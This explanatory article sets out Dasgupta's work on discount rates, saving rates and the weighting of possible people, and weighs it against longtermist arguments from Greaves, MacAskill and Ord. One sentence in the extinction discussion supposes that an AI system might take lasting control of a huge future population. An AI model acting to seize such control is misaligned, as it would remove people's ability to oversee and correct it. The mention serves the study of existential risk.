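# Partha Dasgupta's views on discounting and future people in the debate over longtermism and AI risk

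## Dasgupta, discount rates and longtermism

Partha Dasgupta (born 1942) is an economist at the University of Cambridge who has worked for more than fifty years on what the living owe to future generations. Philosophers now debate much the same question under the name of longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad describe in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Dasgupta holds that the wellbeing of future people should get hardly any less weight just because it comes later, a premise that longtermists need. But he also holds that people who might never be born may count for less than the living, which weakens the case for prioritizing the prevention of human extinction.

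Dasgupta's paper "On the Concept of Optimum Population" (1969) dealt with the population size that a given ethical theory recommends for a given stock of resources. He and the economist Geoffrey Heal then published *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* (1979), on how an economy should use up resources it cannot replace. In *Discounting climate change* (2008) he set out how a society should weigh future costs and benefits, and in *Time and the Generations* (2019) how it should count people not yet born. The UK Treasury commissioned his *Economics of Biodiversity*, better known as the Dasgupta Review (2021), which brought together some four decades of work on nature's place in economics, according to his *Acceptance speech Frontiers Award 16th edition* (2024). *On Natural Capital* came out in Britain in July 2025 and in the United States in January 2026. In it, according to Publishers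 Weekly (2025), he asks what would follow if people put an economic value on nature as they do on other goods. Dasgupta became chairman of the management committee of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2014, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*.

### The consumption discount rate

To compare a cost today with a benefit many years off, economists shrink the later sum by a yearly rate. Dasgupta defines this rate by means of a swap. Society gives up one unit of consumption this year and asks how much extra consumption it would demand next year, on behalf of the people living then, to make the sacrifice worthwhile. If the answer is 1 + ρ units, then ρ is the consumption discount rate. For small yearly rates,

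ρ ≈ δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which wellbeing gets less weight only because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. Inequality aversion, η, is how fast the social value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and η also measures aversion to risk.

The formula follows from a way of adding up wellbeing over time. Write U(C) for the wellbeing that a generation gets from average consumption C. The total that society tries to raise is then

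W = U(C₀) + U(C₁)/(1 + δ) + U(C₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

With a constant η, an extra unit of consumption adds wellbeing in proportion to C raised to the power −η. If consumption grows by g, an extra unit next year adds less wellbeing than one this year, by a factor of (1 + g) to the power η. Pure time preference reduces next year's contribution by a further factor of 1 + δ. The swap leaves W unchanged when 1 + ρ equals the product of these two factors, which is very nearly 1 + δ + ηg when δ and g are small.

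Dasgupta illustrated η with two people, one living on $360 a year and the other on $36,000. At η = 1, a 1% loss to either is equally bad. A 1% loss to the poor person is as bad as a 50% loss to the rich one at η = 2, and a 93% loss at η = 3. He put little trust in this test because real transfers between people change their incentives, and he preferred to judge η by the saving rate it implies.

δ and η represent different attitudes, although raising either one raises ρ in a growing economy. In a shrinking economy, a higher δ still raises ρ, but a higher η lowers it. With δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption falling by 1% a year, ρ is −2%, and an extra unit of consumption next year is worth more than one today because the people who receive it will be poorer. A higher δ would reduce the weight given to those poorer people. Dasgupta mentions American friends who find such examples unrealistic, and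 he reminds them that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa had negative growth between 1970 and 2000.

### Stern, Nordhaus and a loss a century away

The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the UK government, called in 2006 for strong and immediate action. William Nordhaus (1941–2026), the Yale economist and Nobel laureate, had recommended in 1994 that governments tighten controls on carbon gradually over several decades. Both expected the world to keep getting richer. Dasgupta traced their disagreement to δ, although newspaper reports gave the impression that Stern's urgency came from newer climate science. Stern set δ at 0.1% a year and Nordhaus set it at 3%, while both set η at 1.

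If consumption grows by 1.3% a year, as Stern forecasts, ρ is 0.1 + 1.3 = 1.4% for Stern and 3 + 1.3 = 4.3% for Nordhaus. The table shows the present value, at each rate, of a $1 million loss 100 years from now. The last two rows apply the same formula to the values Dasgupta recommends, a δ of about zero and an η of 2 to 3, or perhaps more.

| | δ | η | ρ | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
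| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 4.3% | $14,800 |
| Dasgupta, η = 2 | about 0 | 2 | 2.6% | $76,800 |
| Dasgupta, η = 3 | about 0 | 3 | 3.9% | $21,800 |

Nordhaus's figure is about 17 times smaller than Stern's, and over 200 years it would be roughly 280 times smaller. In 2007 Nordhaus ran Stern's δ and η through his own climate model, and Dasgupta takes the result as confirming that Nordhaus's and Stern's policies differed because of the choice of δ. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, also attributes the disagreement mainly to discounting.

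At η = 3, Dasgupta's ρ is 3.9%, within half a percentage point of Nordhaus's 4.3%, but the two men discount for different reasons. Most of Nordhaus's rate comes from giving losses less weight because they occur later, whereas all of Dasgupta's comes from expecting the people who bear them to be rich. If growth stopped, Nordhaus would still discount at 3% a year and Dasgupta would not discount at all.

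Dasgupta keeps δ so low because at 2% a year the next generation, 35 years on, would get half the weight that the present one gives itself, which he finds difficult to justify. He admits that the case is not conclusive. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who founded the theory of optimum saving in 1928, called it "ethically indefensible" to discount future wellbeing, but Dasgupta remarks that Ramsey was stating a belief without arguing for it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that some plausible conditions on how to rank endless streams of wellbeing require a positive δ. Dasgupta replies that these conditions don't determine its size, so a minute δ will satisfy them.

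Nordhaus instead chose δ and η to fit observed interest rates, growth and saving, on the ground that these reflect what people actually choose. Dasgupta calls this approach democratic and defends it against philosophers who sneer at markets, but he thinks it fails for climate change. An investment that burns fuel can pay its owner well while costing the world more than it yields, so private returns are a poor guide to social ones. The sum W also does not represent a person who lives through time, and people's impatience about their own later years may have little bearing on what they owe their children. Dasgupta also criticises Stern for taking η from consumers' behaviour and δ from moral philosophers, which he calls "neither good economics nor good philosophy".

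The objection about interest rates seems the stronger of the two against Nordhaus, because it holds even if public policy should follow what people want. It does not prove that δ is zero. Dasgupta says only that, in a world without uncertainty, he does not know how to justify a δ much above zero, and that an unconvinced citizen's view should count equally with his. Uncertainty adds a reason for a positive δ, which is the chance each year that humanity ends, or the extinction hazard rate. Stern defended his 0.1% on that ground, so strictly his figure contains no pure time preference.

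### The longtermist argument in steps

Strong longtermism goes further than longtermism and says that in the most important decisions the far future is what matters most. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, gave it its fullest defence, and Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a plainer one. In outline the argument runs:

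1. Very many people may yet live.
2. Their wellbeing counts equally whenever they live.
3. Some acts now change their prospects, among them acts that reduce existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Greaves and colleagues suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years that Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people in each century. That chance alone gives an expected 100 trillion future people. Greaves and MacAskill treat 100 trillion as their most cautious estimate and prefer a figure ten billion times larger, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds.

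Only the claim of equal weight depends on δ. Greaves and colleagues accept that a pound today is worth more than a pound in ten years, because people expect to be richer then and extra pounds do less for the rich. They say joy and pain do not lose value in this way, so in the formula they accept ηg and reject δ. They ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, and they think the reader should clearly save the two. Any δ above roughly 0.8% a year would reverse that verdict.

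To change the future, Greaves and MacAskill look for what they call persistent states, conditions that last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion future people expected, that would save 50 million lives on average, at $400 each. They put the cost of saving a life today with malaria nets at about $4,000.

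A positive δ greatly reduces this sum. Ten billion people a century is 100 million a year. At Nordhaus's 3%, an endless run of such years counts only as much as 34 undiscounted years, or 3.4 billion people. Even if nothing else ever threatened humanity, and leaving aside those already alive, the asteroid system would then save the equivalent of about 1,700 lives, at some $12 million each. On the same assumptions, δ would have to fall to about 0.001% a year for the system to match the nets. Greaves and colleagues' AI example can withstand a higher δ. They suppose that £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001%, and compare this with charities that save about four lives for every £10,000. Here the two are equal at a δ of about 0.25%, still far below the rates that many economists use.

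So Greaves and MacAskill have reason to call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" to their argument, and they cite Dasgupta in support of it. A footnote lists his 2008 paper with works by Ramsey, Stern and others who endorse a zero rate. The citation is fair but slightly firmer than the paper, in which Dasgupta says "approximately zero" and limits the claim to a world without uncertainty. Greaves and MacAskill also describe the zero rate as almost a consensus among moral philosophers and reasonably widespread among economists. The survey they quote for the economists found 38% in agreement. Some philosophers would let people favour their own contemporaries as they favour their friends, but Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this could justify enough discounting to defeat longtermism.

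How one counts possible people matters when judging how bad extinction would be. If humanity dies out, the 100 trillion never exist, and it is not obvious that anyone has lost anything as a result. On a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, extinction harms those who die in it and nobody else. Setting δ at zero does not settle whether a life that never begins is a loss, because δ only sets the weight given to wellbeing that somebody will enjoy. Greaves and colleagues concede that the case for reducing extinction risk "hangs on our moral view". They reply that extinction is only one of the persistent states. If an AI system, or a dictator armed with one, took lasting control, a huge population might live under it, and work that affected how well those people lived would matter even to someone who does not count never being born as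 a loss.

Greaves and MacAskill begin from total utilitarianism and relax it later. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing over everyone who ever lives. It counts adding a happy life as a gain, just as it counts improving an existing one, so on this view extinction is an astronomically large loss. Summing wellbeing also leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some larger population whose lives are all barely worth living is better. For example, two trillion people with one unit of wellbeing each have a larger total than ten billion people with 100 units each, who have one trillion. Many philosophers find this conclusion hard to accept, but they disagree about what should replace total utilitarianism. Dasgupta's own proposal, Generation-Relative Utilitarianism,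 lets a generation give possible people less weight than itself and its existing children.

The following sections cover Dasgupta's saving-rate argument, Greaves's use of it, and related reasoning by the philosopher Toby Ord. They then contrast Dasgupta's population ethics with strong longtermism, and his account of human extinction with the view that AI risk should be a priority.

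## Dasgupta's saving-rate argument and its use by Greaves and Ord

Dasgupta finds the philosophers' case against pure time preference "hard to rebut". Accepting it puts δ close to zero, which leaves η as the only ethical parameter in the formula ρ ≈ δ + ηg. He concludes that η must then reflect all of society's concern about how consumption differs between generations, which he thinks is a lot to express in a single number. Few people have intuitions about η itself, so he works out what share of its output a society ought to save at each value of η, and judges the value by whether that share seems reasonable.

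### Saving in a simple economy

In Dasgupta's model economy, each year's output is a fixed fraction r of wealth, which includes buildings, machines, skills, knowledge, health and ecosystems. Any output that people do not consume adds to wealth. Population stays constant, nothing is uncertain, and productivity rises only if people invest. Society chooses the consumption path that maximizes W, the sum of every generation's wellbeing discounted at the rate δ.

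On the best path, ρ must equal r. If ρ were lower, investment would return more than society demands for giving up a unit of consumption today, so society should save more. The extra saving makes later people richer relative to those alive now, which raises ρ until the two rates meet. If ρ were higher than r, society should save less. Setting δ + ηg equal to r gives the growth rate of consumption on the best path:

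g ≈ (r − δ)/η

Wealth grows at the same rate, so each year society has to add g times its wealth. Its output is r times its wealth. The share of output that it saves is therefore g/r, or

s ≈ (r − δ)/(ηr)

Dasgupta sets r at 4% and δ at Stern's figure of 0.1%. The table gives his results for saving, and its last column follows from the growth formula.

| η | Share of output saved | Consumption in 100 years, relative to today |
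|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 46 times |
| 2 | 49% | 7 times |
| 3 | 32% | 3.6 times |
| 4 | 24% | 2.6 times |

At η = 1, people today would live on 3% of what they produce so that people a century later could consume 46 times as much. Dasgupta calls this saving rate absurd and thinks it shows that η = 1, the value both Stern and Nordhaus chose, reflects too little aversion to inequality. With η still at 1 and δ at exactly zero, the formula gives a saving rate of 100%, so society would never consume anything. He finds the other three rates far more palatable and recommends an η of 2 to 3, "but perhaps even beyond". Elsewhere in the same paper he gives the range as 2 to 4 and as 1.5 to 3, so he seems surer that 1 is too low than of the right value.

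A higher δ would also reduce saving. With Nordhaus's values, a δ of 3% and an η of 1, the share saved is 25%, almost the same as in the last row of the table. Dasgupta prefers to raise η, which lowers saving only because later people will be richer. In a growing economy, a high η favours the present generation because it is the poorest. As η rises without limit, saving falls to zero and every generation consumes the same amount.

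η also measures aversion to risk. If the return on wealth is uncertain and η is above 1, society should save more as a precaution. Dasgupta calculates that when the standard deviation of the return is as large as its average, the best saving share rises from 49% to 52% at η = 2, and from 32% to 38% at η = 3. With twice that standard deviation, the share at η = 3 is 48%. When the risk is very large, the model has no best policy. At η = 1, risk makes no difference to saving, which he considers another fault of that value.

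### Stern's objection and other evidence on η

Stern complained in 2008 that the model behind the 97% figure is very artificial. "Of course it is," Dasgupta replied, but he added that nobody can tell which assumption produces the results in Stern's own computer runs. He thinks stark models are the way to test an ethical assumption, and that a good value of η should give sensible advice in any possible world, not just the one people think they know.

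The economist Brad DeLong had already criticised Dasgupta in 2006 for leaving out technical progress. If progress will make later generations richer however much people save, the present generation has less reason to make sacrifices for them. Dasgupta answered that his measure of wealth includes knowledge and skills, so investment already accounts for any rise in productivity.

The numbers depend heavily on this point. In 1972 Stern and the economist James Mirrlees studied an economy in which productivity grows by 3% a year regardless of saving and the owners of capital receive 37.5% of income. With δ = 0 and η = 2, the best saving share there is between 19% and 29%, compared with 50% in Dasgupta's economy. Stern's later values, δ = 0.1% and η = 1, would give a long-run saving share of about 36% in such an economy, which is within the range Dasgupta finds palatable. So Dasgupta's model gives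 a good reason to reject η = 1 as a rule for every possible economy, but a weaker reason to prefer an η of 2 or 3 in the actual one.

*Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017), a survey mainly of the economics literature on discount rates, describes other ways to choose η. One is to imagine taking £40,000 from someone who has £100,000 and giving it to someone who has £20,000, with three quarters of it lost on the way. Anyone who thinks the result is neither better nor worse accepts an η of about 1.2. At Dasgupta's η of 2, the transfer would be worth making even if only about £3,100 arrived. Dasgupta's own test, with people on $360 and $36,000 a year, has similarly strong implications, although even the 93% loss at η = 3 leaves the rich person $2,520, about seven times what the poor person has.

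Behavioural evidence on the value of η is mixed. Greaves reports an estimate of 2 to 4 from the insurance people buy. Stern inferred an η of 1.97 from British tax policy in 1973–4, but the same method gives only 1.3 to 1.4 for the late 1990s. Greaves warns that the η people use does not settle which η a government should use. Dasgupta mentions an estimate of 2 to 4 from American consumers, though only "if we are forced to go empirical".

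Rich countries' low spending on foreign aid is harder to reconcile with a high η. Dasgupta puts average consumption in rich countries at about 20 times that in poor ones. An extra dollar would therefore do 400 times as much good in a poor country at η = 2, and 8,000 times as much at η = 3. The economist Thomas Schelling saw a contradiction between rich countries' reluctance to give aid and their professed concern about the climate. Dasgupta replies that rich countries have a particular responsibility for climate change, whereas poverty abroad has many causes, including bad government, that outsiders can do little about. He admits that this argument is not conclusive. It also bases the case for helping future victims of warming on responsibility, not on η. Taken at face value, an η of 2 or 3 is a strong reason to spend more on the poorest people alive today, which competes with spending on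 the far future.

### Greaves's three uses of Dasgupta

Greaves cites Dasgupta's 2008 paper on three points about δ. She lists him among the current authors who treat impartiality between earlier and later wellbeing as an axiom. Her description is firmer than Dasgupta's own wording, as is the citation by Greaves and MacAskill.

Her survey also contains arguments for a zero δ that his paper lacks. One comes from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life is better for her and worse for no one, but a positive δ can make it count as the worse outcome. Greaves adds that if a positive δ also applied to the past, past deaths would be worse than deaths now, which she calls absurd.

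Her second use of Dasgupta concerns the charge that a zero δ demands too much of the present generation. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible conditions, people would have to save over two-thirds of their income. Greaves compares this with the complaint that utilitarianism would make the rich give most of their wealth to the poor. She finds the charge about saving more compelling, because the sacrifice would benefit people who will already be richer than those making it. She cites Dasgupta, along with the economists Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz, for the reply that wellbeing must level off faster as consumption rises, which means η must be higher. With δ = 0, the saving share in Dasgupta's economy is 1/η, so an η of 1.5 gives two-thirds and an η of 3 gives one third.

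This reply lets longtermists keep δ at zero without asking people today to live in poverty for the sake of rich descendants. They can also reply that counting future wellbeing equally does not oblige anyone to maximise the total. Mogensen, however, suggests that the philosophers who agree on a zero δ may have neglected agent-relative reasons, such as reasons to favour people close to oneself.

Greaves's third use concerns infinite futures. Without discounting, the sum of wellbeing over an infinite future may be infinite or have no definite value, and theorems like Koopmans's also count against a zero δ. Dasgupta replies that a minute δ is enough, which Greaves calls "perhaps the most powerful response" for practical purposes, though not as a matter of fundamental principle. Her example of an acceptable rate is 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, which would barely reduce the weight given to wellbeing a billion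 years from now.

Dasgupta's phrase "approximately zero" is too imprecise for longtermists, though. Even at a δ of 0.0001% a year, an endless future counts for only as much as a million undiscounted years, which is a thousandth of the billion years that Greaves and colleagues consider possible.

Nordhaus and others argue that a climate project should earn at least as much as ordinary investment. In a preprint of the survey *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves cites Dasgupta for the point that the return on ordinary investment is the right discount rate only if society already saves the optimal amount. For example, with r at 4%, δ at 0 and η at 2, Dasgupta's model recommends saving half of output. A society that saves only 20% grows at 0.8% a year, so its discount rate ρ is 1.6%. For that society, investing in a project that returns 3% is better than consuming the money, although an investment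 that returns 4% would be better still.

### Ord on growth and extinction

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord explains why a high η does not directly weaken the case for preventing extinction, even though it raises ρ in a growing economy. Like Greaves and colleagues, he applies the term ηg only to money and to things that money can easily buy. Preventing extinction gives people their whole lives, and Ord says that the richer they are, "the more they would benefit from avoiding ruin or oblivion". When the benefit is wellbeing itself, he sets ηg to zero, which leaves only δ.

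Ord does not cite Dasgupta in this passage, but their positions are consistent. Dasgupta discounts wellbeing only at δ in his sum W, and he derives ρ for small changes in consumption. Greaves likewise notes that the usual framework takes population size as given and deals with small changes to an expected path. To compare paths as different as survival and extinction, one has to go back to the sum of wellbeing and evaluate each path directly.

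Suppose consumption per person grew by 1.3% a year for a thousand years. People would then consume about 400,000 times as much as people do today. At η = 2 and δ = 0, an extra pound for one of them would be worth about six trillionths of an extra pound now. But their wellbeing would still carry full weight, and each of them would have more of it than people have today, so it would be a mistake to discount their lives at the rate used for their money.

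Once growth is set aside, δ matters a great deal. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord calls the choice of discount rate "crucially important" for options that could affect humanity's entire future, although he also looks for comparisons where the rate is not crucial.

### A ceiling on wellbeing

A high η does still affect the value of the future, by limiting how much better a rich life can be than a modest one. Dasgupta notes that if η is constant and above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can break through. At η = 2 the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption c is

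u(c) = b − 1/c

where b is the ceiling. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to wellbeing, while doubling it from 100 to 200 adds only 0.005. If b is 2, a person with a consumption of 1 has a wellbeing of 1, a person with 100 has 1.99, and nobody can ever have more than 2.

At η = 1, wellbeing has no ceiling. The matching function is u(c) = 1 + ln c, which also gives a wellbeing of 1 at a consumption of 1. If today's consumption is 1, someone living after the thousand years of growth would have a wellbeing of about 14 at η = 1, but just under 2 at η = 2. Raising η from 1 to 2 therefore makes the loss of that person's life about one-seventh as bad. This weakens the case for preventing extinction, but by much less than the number of future people in longtermist arguments strengthens it. An expected 100 trillion future people is more than ten thousand for each person now alive.

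At high η, then, the value of the future depends mainly on how many people will live. If there are N of them and all are well off, their total wellbeing is close to b × N, and making them ten times richer hardly changes it. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord pictures the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time and the value of the whole future as the area under it. Extinction cuts the curve short, while economic growth can raise it only until people's wellbeing nears the ceiling. A high η therefore weakens the longtermist case for faster growth much more than the case for preventing extinction. This is an inference from Dasgupta's function, which he did not apply to extinction in his 2008 paper. The ceiling also applies only to the wellbeing that comes from consumption. Greaves lists relationships, health and a sense of purpose among the other things that make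 lives go well, and these might keep improving after extra consumption has stopped helping.

The value of b now matters. In the saving problem, adding the same constant to every generation's wellbeing changes no decision, so Dasgupta can leave b out and write wellbeing at η = 2 as −1/c. But if b were zero, every life would have negative wellbeing, however rich the person, and extinction would be a gain under total utilitarianism. A life would be worth living only if consumption were above 2 with b at 0.5, or above 0.5 with b at 2. The tests Dasgupta uses to choose η cannot determine b, because they compare richer people with poorer people and never compare a life with no life. Multiplying b by N also assumes that people who might never be born count as fully as everyone else, which Dasgupta does not accept.

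## How Dasgupta counts people who may never be born

Dasgupta gave his reasons in *Birth and Death*, a 2016 working paper that became the main essay of *Time and the Generations* (2019). The essay starts from total utilitarianism and ends with Generation-Relative Utilitarianism, which still adds up wellbeing but lets the living generation decide how much weight to give possible people.

### The Genesis Problem

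In what Dasgupta calls the Genesis Problem, an outside observer decides how many people to create in an empty world with limited resources. Time plays no part, and everyone is alike and gets an equal share. If each of N people consumes C and gets wellbeing U(C), a total utilitarian observer chooses the N that maximizes

N × U(C)

More people means less consumption for each, so the observer has to trade numbers against living standards.

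Suppose there are 100 units of consumption to share equally, and wellbeing is 1 − 1/C, which is the earlier function for η = 2 with the ceiling b set at 1. Someone who consumes one unit has a wellbeing of zero, a life that is neither good nor bad for them. Ten people would have a wellbeing of 0.9 each, for a total of 9. Ninety people would have 0.1 each, also for a total of 9. The best number is 50 people, who would consume 2 units each and have a total wellbeing of 25. The table repeats the calculation for higher values of η.

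| η | Best number of people | Consumption each (neutral life = 1) | Wellbeing each (ceiling = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 58 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 63 | 1.59 | 0.75 |

A higher η makes wellbeing level off sooner as consumption rises. Once people are a little above the neutral level, extra consumption does little for them, and the observer can add more wellbeing by creating more people. A high η kept the present generation from living on almost nothing in the saving problem, but here it pushes everyone's consumption down towards the neutral level. At any η above 1, the best consumption level in this example is less than 2.7 times the neutral level, and it is lower still if the extra people also produce something.

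The economist Eric Maskin, in his *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, describes the result as lives that are barely good. With Dasgupta's function, that description fits people's consumption but not their wellbeing. At η = 4, people consume only 59% more than the neutral level, yet they have three quarters of the maximum possible wellbeing. The result is therefore less like the Repugnant Conclusion than the consumption figures suggest.

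Dasgupta does not reject total utilitarianism for this reason. He argues that if zero marks the point where a life stops being good, any life above it is good. Maskin finds the logic unassailable but allows one exception. If the observer were a parent, he might want his children's lives to be very good, and so create only those whose wellbeing would exceed some critical level.

Maskin also doubts that η belongs in this problem. He says aversion to inequality concerns how society combines different people's wellbeing, and total utilitarianism just adds it up. The problem also involves no uncertainty, so attitudes to risk seem irrelevant. Extra consumption may still add less to the wellbeing of richer people, but Dasgupta's preference for an η of 2 to 3 came from thinking about saving and may not apply here. At an η of 0.5, the best living standard would be four times the neutral level.

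### From an outside observer to the living generation

Dasgupta objects that total utilitarianism ignores the difference between a living person and a possible one. He illustrates this with a case called Replacement, which the philosophers S.J. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek retell in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. A woman will soon die without help. Someone can either save her, giving her 50 more happy years, or let her die and create another person who will have 50 equally happy years. Total happiness is the same either way, but many people see a stronger reason to save her. She would lose something by dying, whereas nobody bears a loss if the other person never exists. The case supports giving possible people a weight below 1, although it does not show how far below.

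Dasgupta also treats parents and prospective parents as the ones making the choice. Their decisions affect population most, and they need reasons they can justify to themselves. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher whose utilitarianism Dasgupta starts from, wrote of "the point of view of the Universe", from which nobody's good matters more than anyone else's. Dasgupta and Beard reply in a chapter of *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, edited by Roussos and Bowman (2021), that no such point of view is available.

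Dasgupta explains what those reasons may be by drawing on the agent-centred prerogative, which the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982. It permits people to give their own interests extra weight, up to a limit. If the limit is ten to one, a person may refuse a sacrifice unless it would benefit others more than about ten times as much as it would harm her.

Dasgupta uses a weaker version of the prerogative to favour oneself. His decision-maker is not allowed to favour herself over other living people, or over children she already has. She may give less weight only to people who do not yet exist, and she knows that any child she has will share the family's resources equally. Among living people such prerogatives are mutual, since each may favour herself over the others, but possible people cannot favour themselves in return.

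In his 2008 paper on climate change, Dasgupta kept agent-relative ethics out of public decisions. But he had already developed a generation-relative ethics of population in *Population, consumption and resources* (1997), so the later book was not a sudden change of mind. The most likely explanation is that the two subjects involve different decisions. A government choosing a discount rate can take future people's existence more or less as given, while parents choosing how many children to have are deciding whether some of those people will exist.

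### The weight on possible people

Dasgupta and Beard put the idea into a model with two stages. First, N₀ adults choose to have N₁ children. Then the adults work, and everyone shares the output equally. The adults maximize

V = N₀U(C) + μN₁U(C)

where μ is the weight on possible people, between 0 and 1. Total utilitarianism sets μ at 1.

An extra child adds μU(C) to V but leaves everyone else with slightly less. If the adults are just replacing themselves, so that N₁ equals N₀, they have reached the best number when

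U(C) = [(1 + μ)/2μ] × C × U′(C)

where U′(C) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. At μ = 1 the term in brackets is 1. At μ = 0.05 it is 10.5, so a child's life must be much better before it justifies the cost to the others. With η at 2, the best living standard is 11.5 times the neutral level, compared with twice the neutral level under total utilitarianism.

The theory can rank the same two outcomes differently before and after a birth. Suppose a couple's combined wellbeing is 100 without a child and 97 with one, and the child's would be 40. At μ = 0.05, they count only 2 of the child's 40, so having the child scores 99 and they decide against it. If they have the child anyway, its wellbeing counts fully, and the outcome with the child now scores 137 against 100. Critics have called this incoherent. Dasgupta answers that it would be incoherent only if someone were ranking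 outcomes from no particular standpoint, and that in his theory the ranking is supposed to depend on the state from which people judge. That seems a fair reply for parents making a decision, but it is less help to anyone who wants to know which outcome is better regardless of standpoint.

Maskin suggests, but does not recommend, a version closer to Scheffler's idea, in which one person gives full weight to herself and the weight μ to everybody else, living or possible. In a world of billions, her extra weight is negligible and almost everyone else gets the same weight, so the best population is nearly the same as under total utilitarianism. Dasgupta gets a much smaller one because he gives full weight to the whole living generation and less to possible people, which goes further than permitting each person to favour herself.

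### An optimum of 0.5 to 5 billion

Dasgupta and Beard apply the model to a world of 7.6 billion people, half of them working, with an output of $116 trillion a year. They assume that humanity uses nature's services 1.5 times as fast as nature can supply them, and reduce the world's productive capacity accordingly. They also assume that output grows with the square root of the workforce and that a life is neutral when a person consumes $1,500 a year. On these assumptions, Earth could support 320 billion people at the neutral level. With η at 2 and μ at 0.05, the optimum population is 2.4 billion, with each person living on $17,250 a year. Total utilitarianism would recommend 80 billion people.

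They call their choice of 0.05 "a lunge in the dark", and the table shows that the choice makes a great difference. The population figures in the rows for 0.05 and 1 are theirs, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| μ | Best consumption per person | Optimum population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $77,250 | 0.12 billion |
| 0.05 | $17,250 | 2.4 billion |
| 0.1 | $9,750 | 7.6 billion |
| 0.5 | $3,750 | 51 billion |
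| 1 | $3,000 | 80 billion |

Doubling μ from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the optimum population to the size the world's population already was. If the neutral level were $3,000 instead of $1,500, the optimum at μ = 0.05 would fall to about 0.6 billion.

In *Time and the Generations* Dasgupta puts the optimal world population at 0.5 to 5 billion, according to the philosopher Philip Cafaro in *What is the optimal human population?*, an article for an advocacy group concerned with overpopulation. Cafaro attributes the wide range to uncertainty about what nature can supply, how much future people should count, and how to balance population size against consumption. The economist Robert Solow, who wrote the book's foreword, doubted that such low values of μ fit the way people feel about their own grandchildren. Dasgupta admitted that he had worked back to those values from population figures, so the estimates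 are not independent evidence that the world has too many people.

A simpler calculation in the same book does not use μ. Dasgupta and the demographer Aisha Dasgupta put sustainable world output at roughly $70 trillion a year and choose $20,000 as a good income, because reported happiness in rich countries does not rise noticeably with income above that level. Dividing the output by that income gives 3.5 billion people. At $10,000 each, the answer is 7 billion. This calculation relies on less ethical theory, and it is easier to see which changes would produce a different answer.

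All these estimates concern how many people should be alive at one time. *Climate change and optimum population* (Greaves 2017) also covers the best number over the next few decades. Longtermist arguments depend more on how many people will ever live. If 2.4 billion people were always alive and each lived for 80 years, three billion would be born every century, and 30 quadrillion over a billion years. A small optimum population is therefore compatible with an enormous number of future people. Dasgupta and Beard even think a smaller population would help humanity survive, because larger populations need more infrastructure, which makes them more vulnerable to shocks.

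### What the weight does to strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill argue in one section of their paper that strong longtermism does not need total utilitarianism, but they do not discuss Dasgupta's population ethics there. They again answer person-affecting views by arguing that work on AI could improve the lives of a huge future population that will exist either way.

Some person-affecting views don't allow that answer. A "narrow" view holds that we cannot compare two outcomes if different people exist in them. Greaves and MacAskill reject such views as implausible because almost any large intervention changes who is born. A "wide" view matches each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compares their wellbeing pair by pair, so it can still count a better-run future as an improvement. Greaves and MacAskill add that their AI example works even if one expects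 the future to be bad on balance, since making a bad future less bad is worthwhile.

Longtermists can accept Dasgupta's theory more easily than a person-affecting view, because it still gives some weight to a possible person's wellbeing. How much difference this makes depends on whether the weight, μ, is the same for all possible people or is applied again with each generation.

With a fixed weight of one tenth, 100 trillion future lives count as 10 trillion, which is still more than a thousand for each person now alive. But that weight can change some decisions. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, an asteroid deflection system is ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets, so a weight of one tenth makes the two equal. Dasgupta and Beard's weight of 0.05 makes the nets twice as good. But with the far larger estimate of the number of future lives that Greaves and MacAskill prefer, even a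 weight of 0.05 would make no practical difference.

A compounding weight would be devastating. If each generation counts half as much as the one before, and all are the same size, then the later generations together count for

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

present generation, however long humanity lasts. At a compounding weight of 0.05 they would count for about a nineteenth of one. Longtermists could then multiply the length of the future by a billion without changing anything.

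We cannot tell from the two-stage model which form Dasgupta intends, because it contains only one generation of possible people. In the book's model of an indefinite future, he multiplies the wellbeing of later generations by the chance that humanity survives long enough for them to exist, and applies μ as a separate reduction for possible people. The survival chance compounds, but longtermists already allow for it when they estimate how many people to expect.

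A fixed μ also fits his other views much better. If generations are 35 years apart, a compounding weight of one half is equivalent to a pure time preference of 2% a year, the rate he finds difficult to justify. A compounding weight of 0.05 would amount to about 9% a year, three times Nordhaus's rate. He also gives possible people less weight because they do not yet exist, which is equally true of someone who might be born in 50 years and someone who might be born in 50,000.

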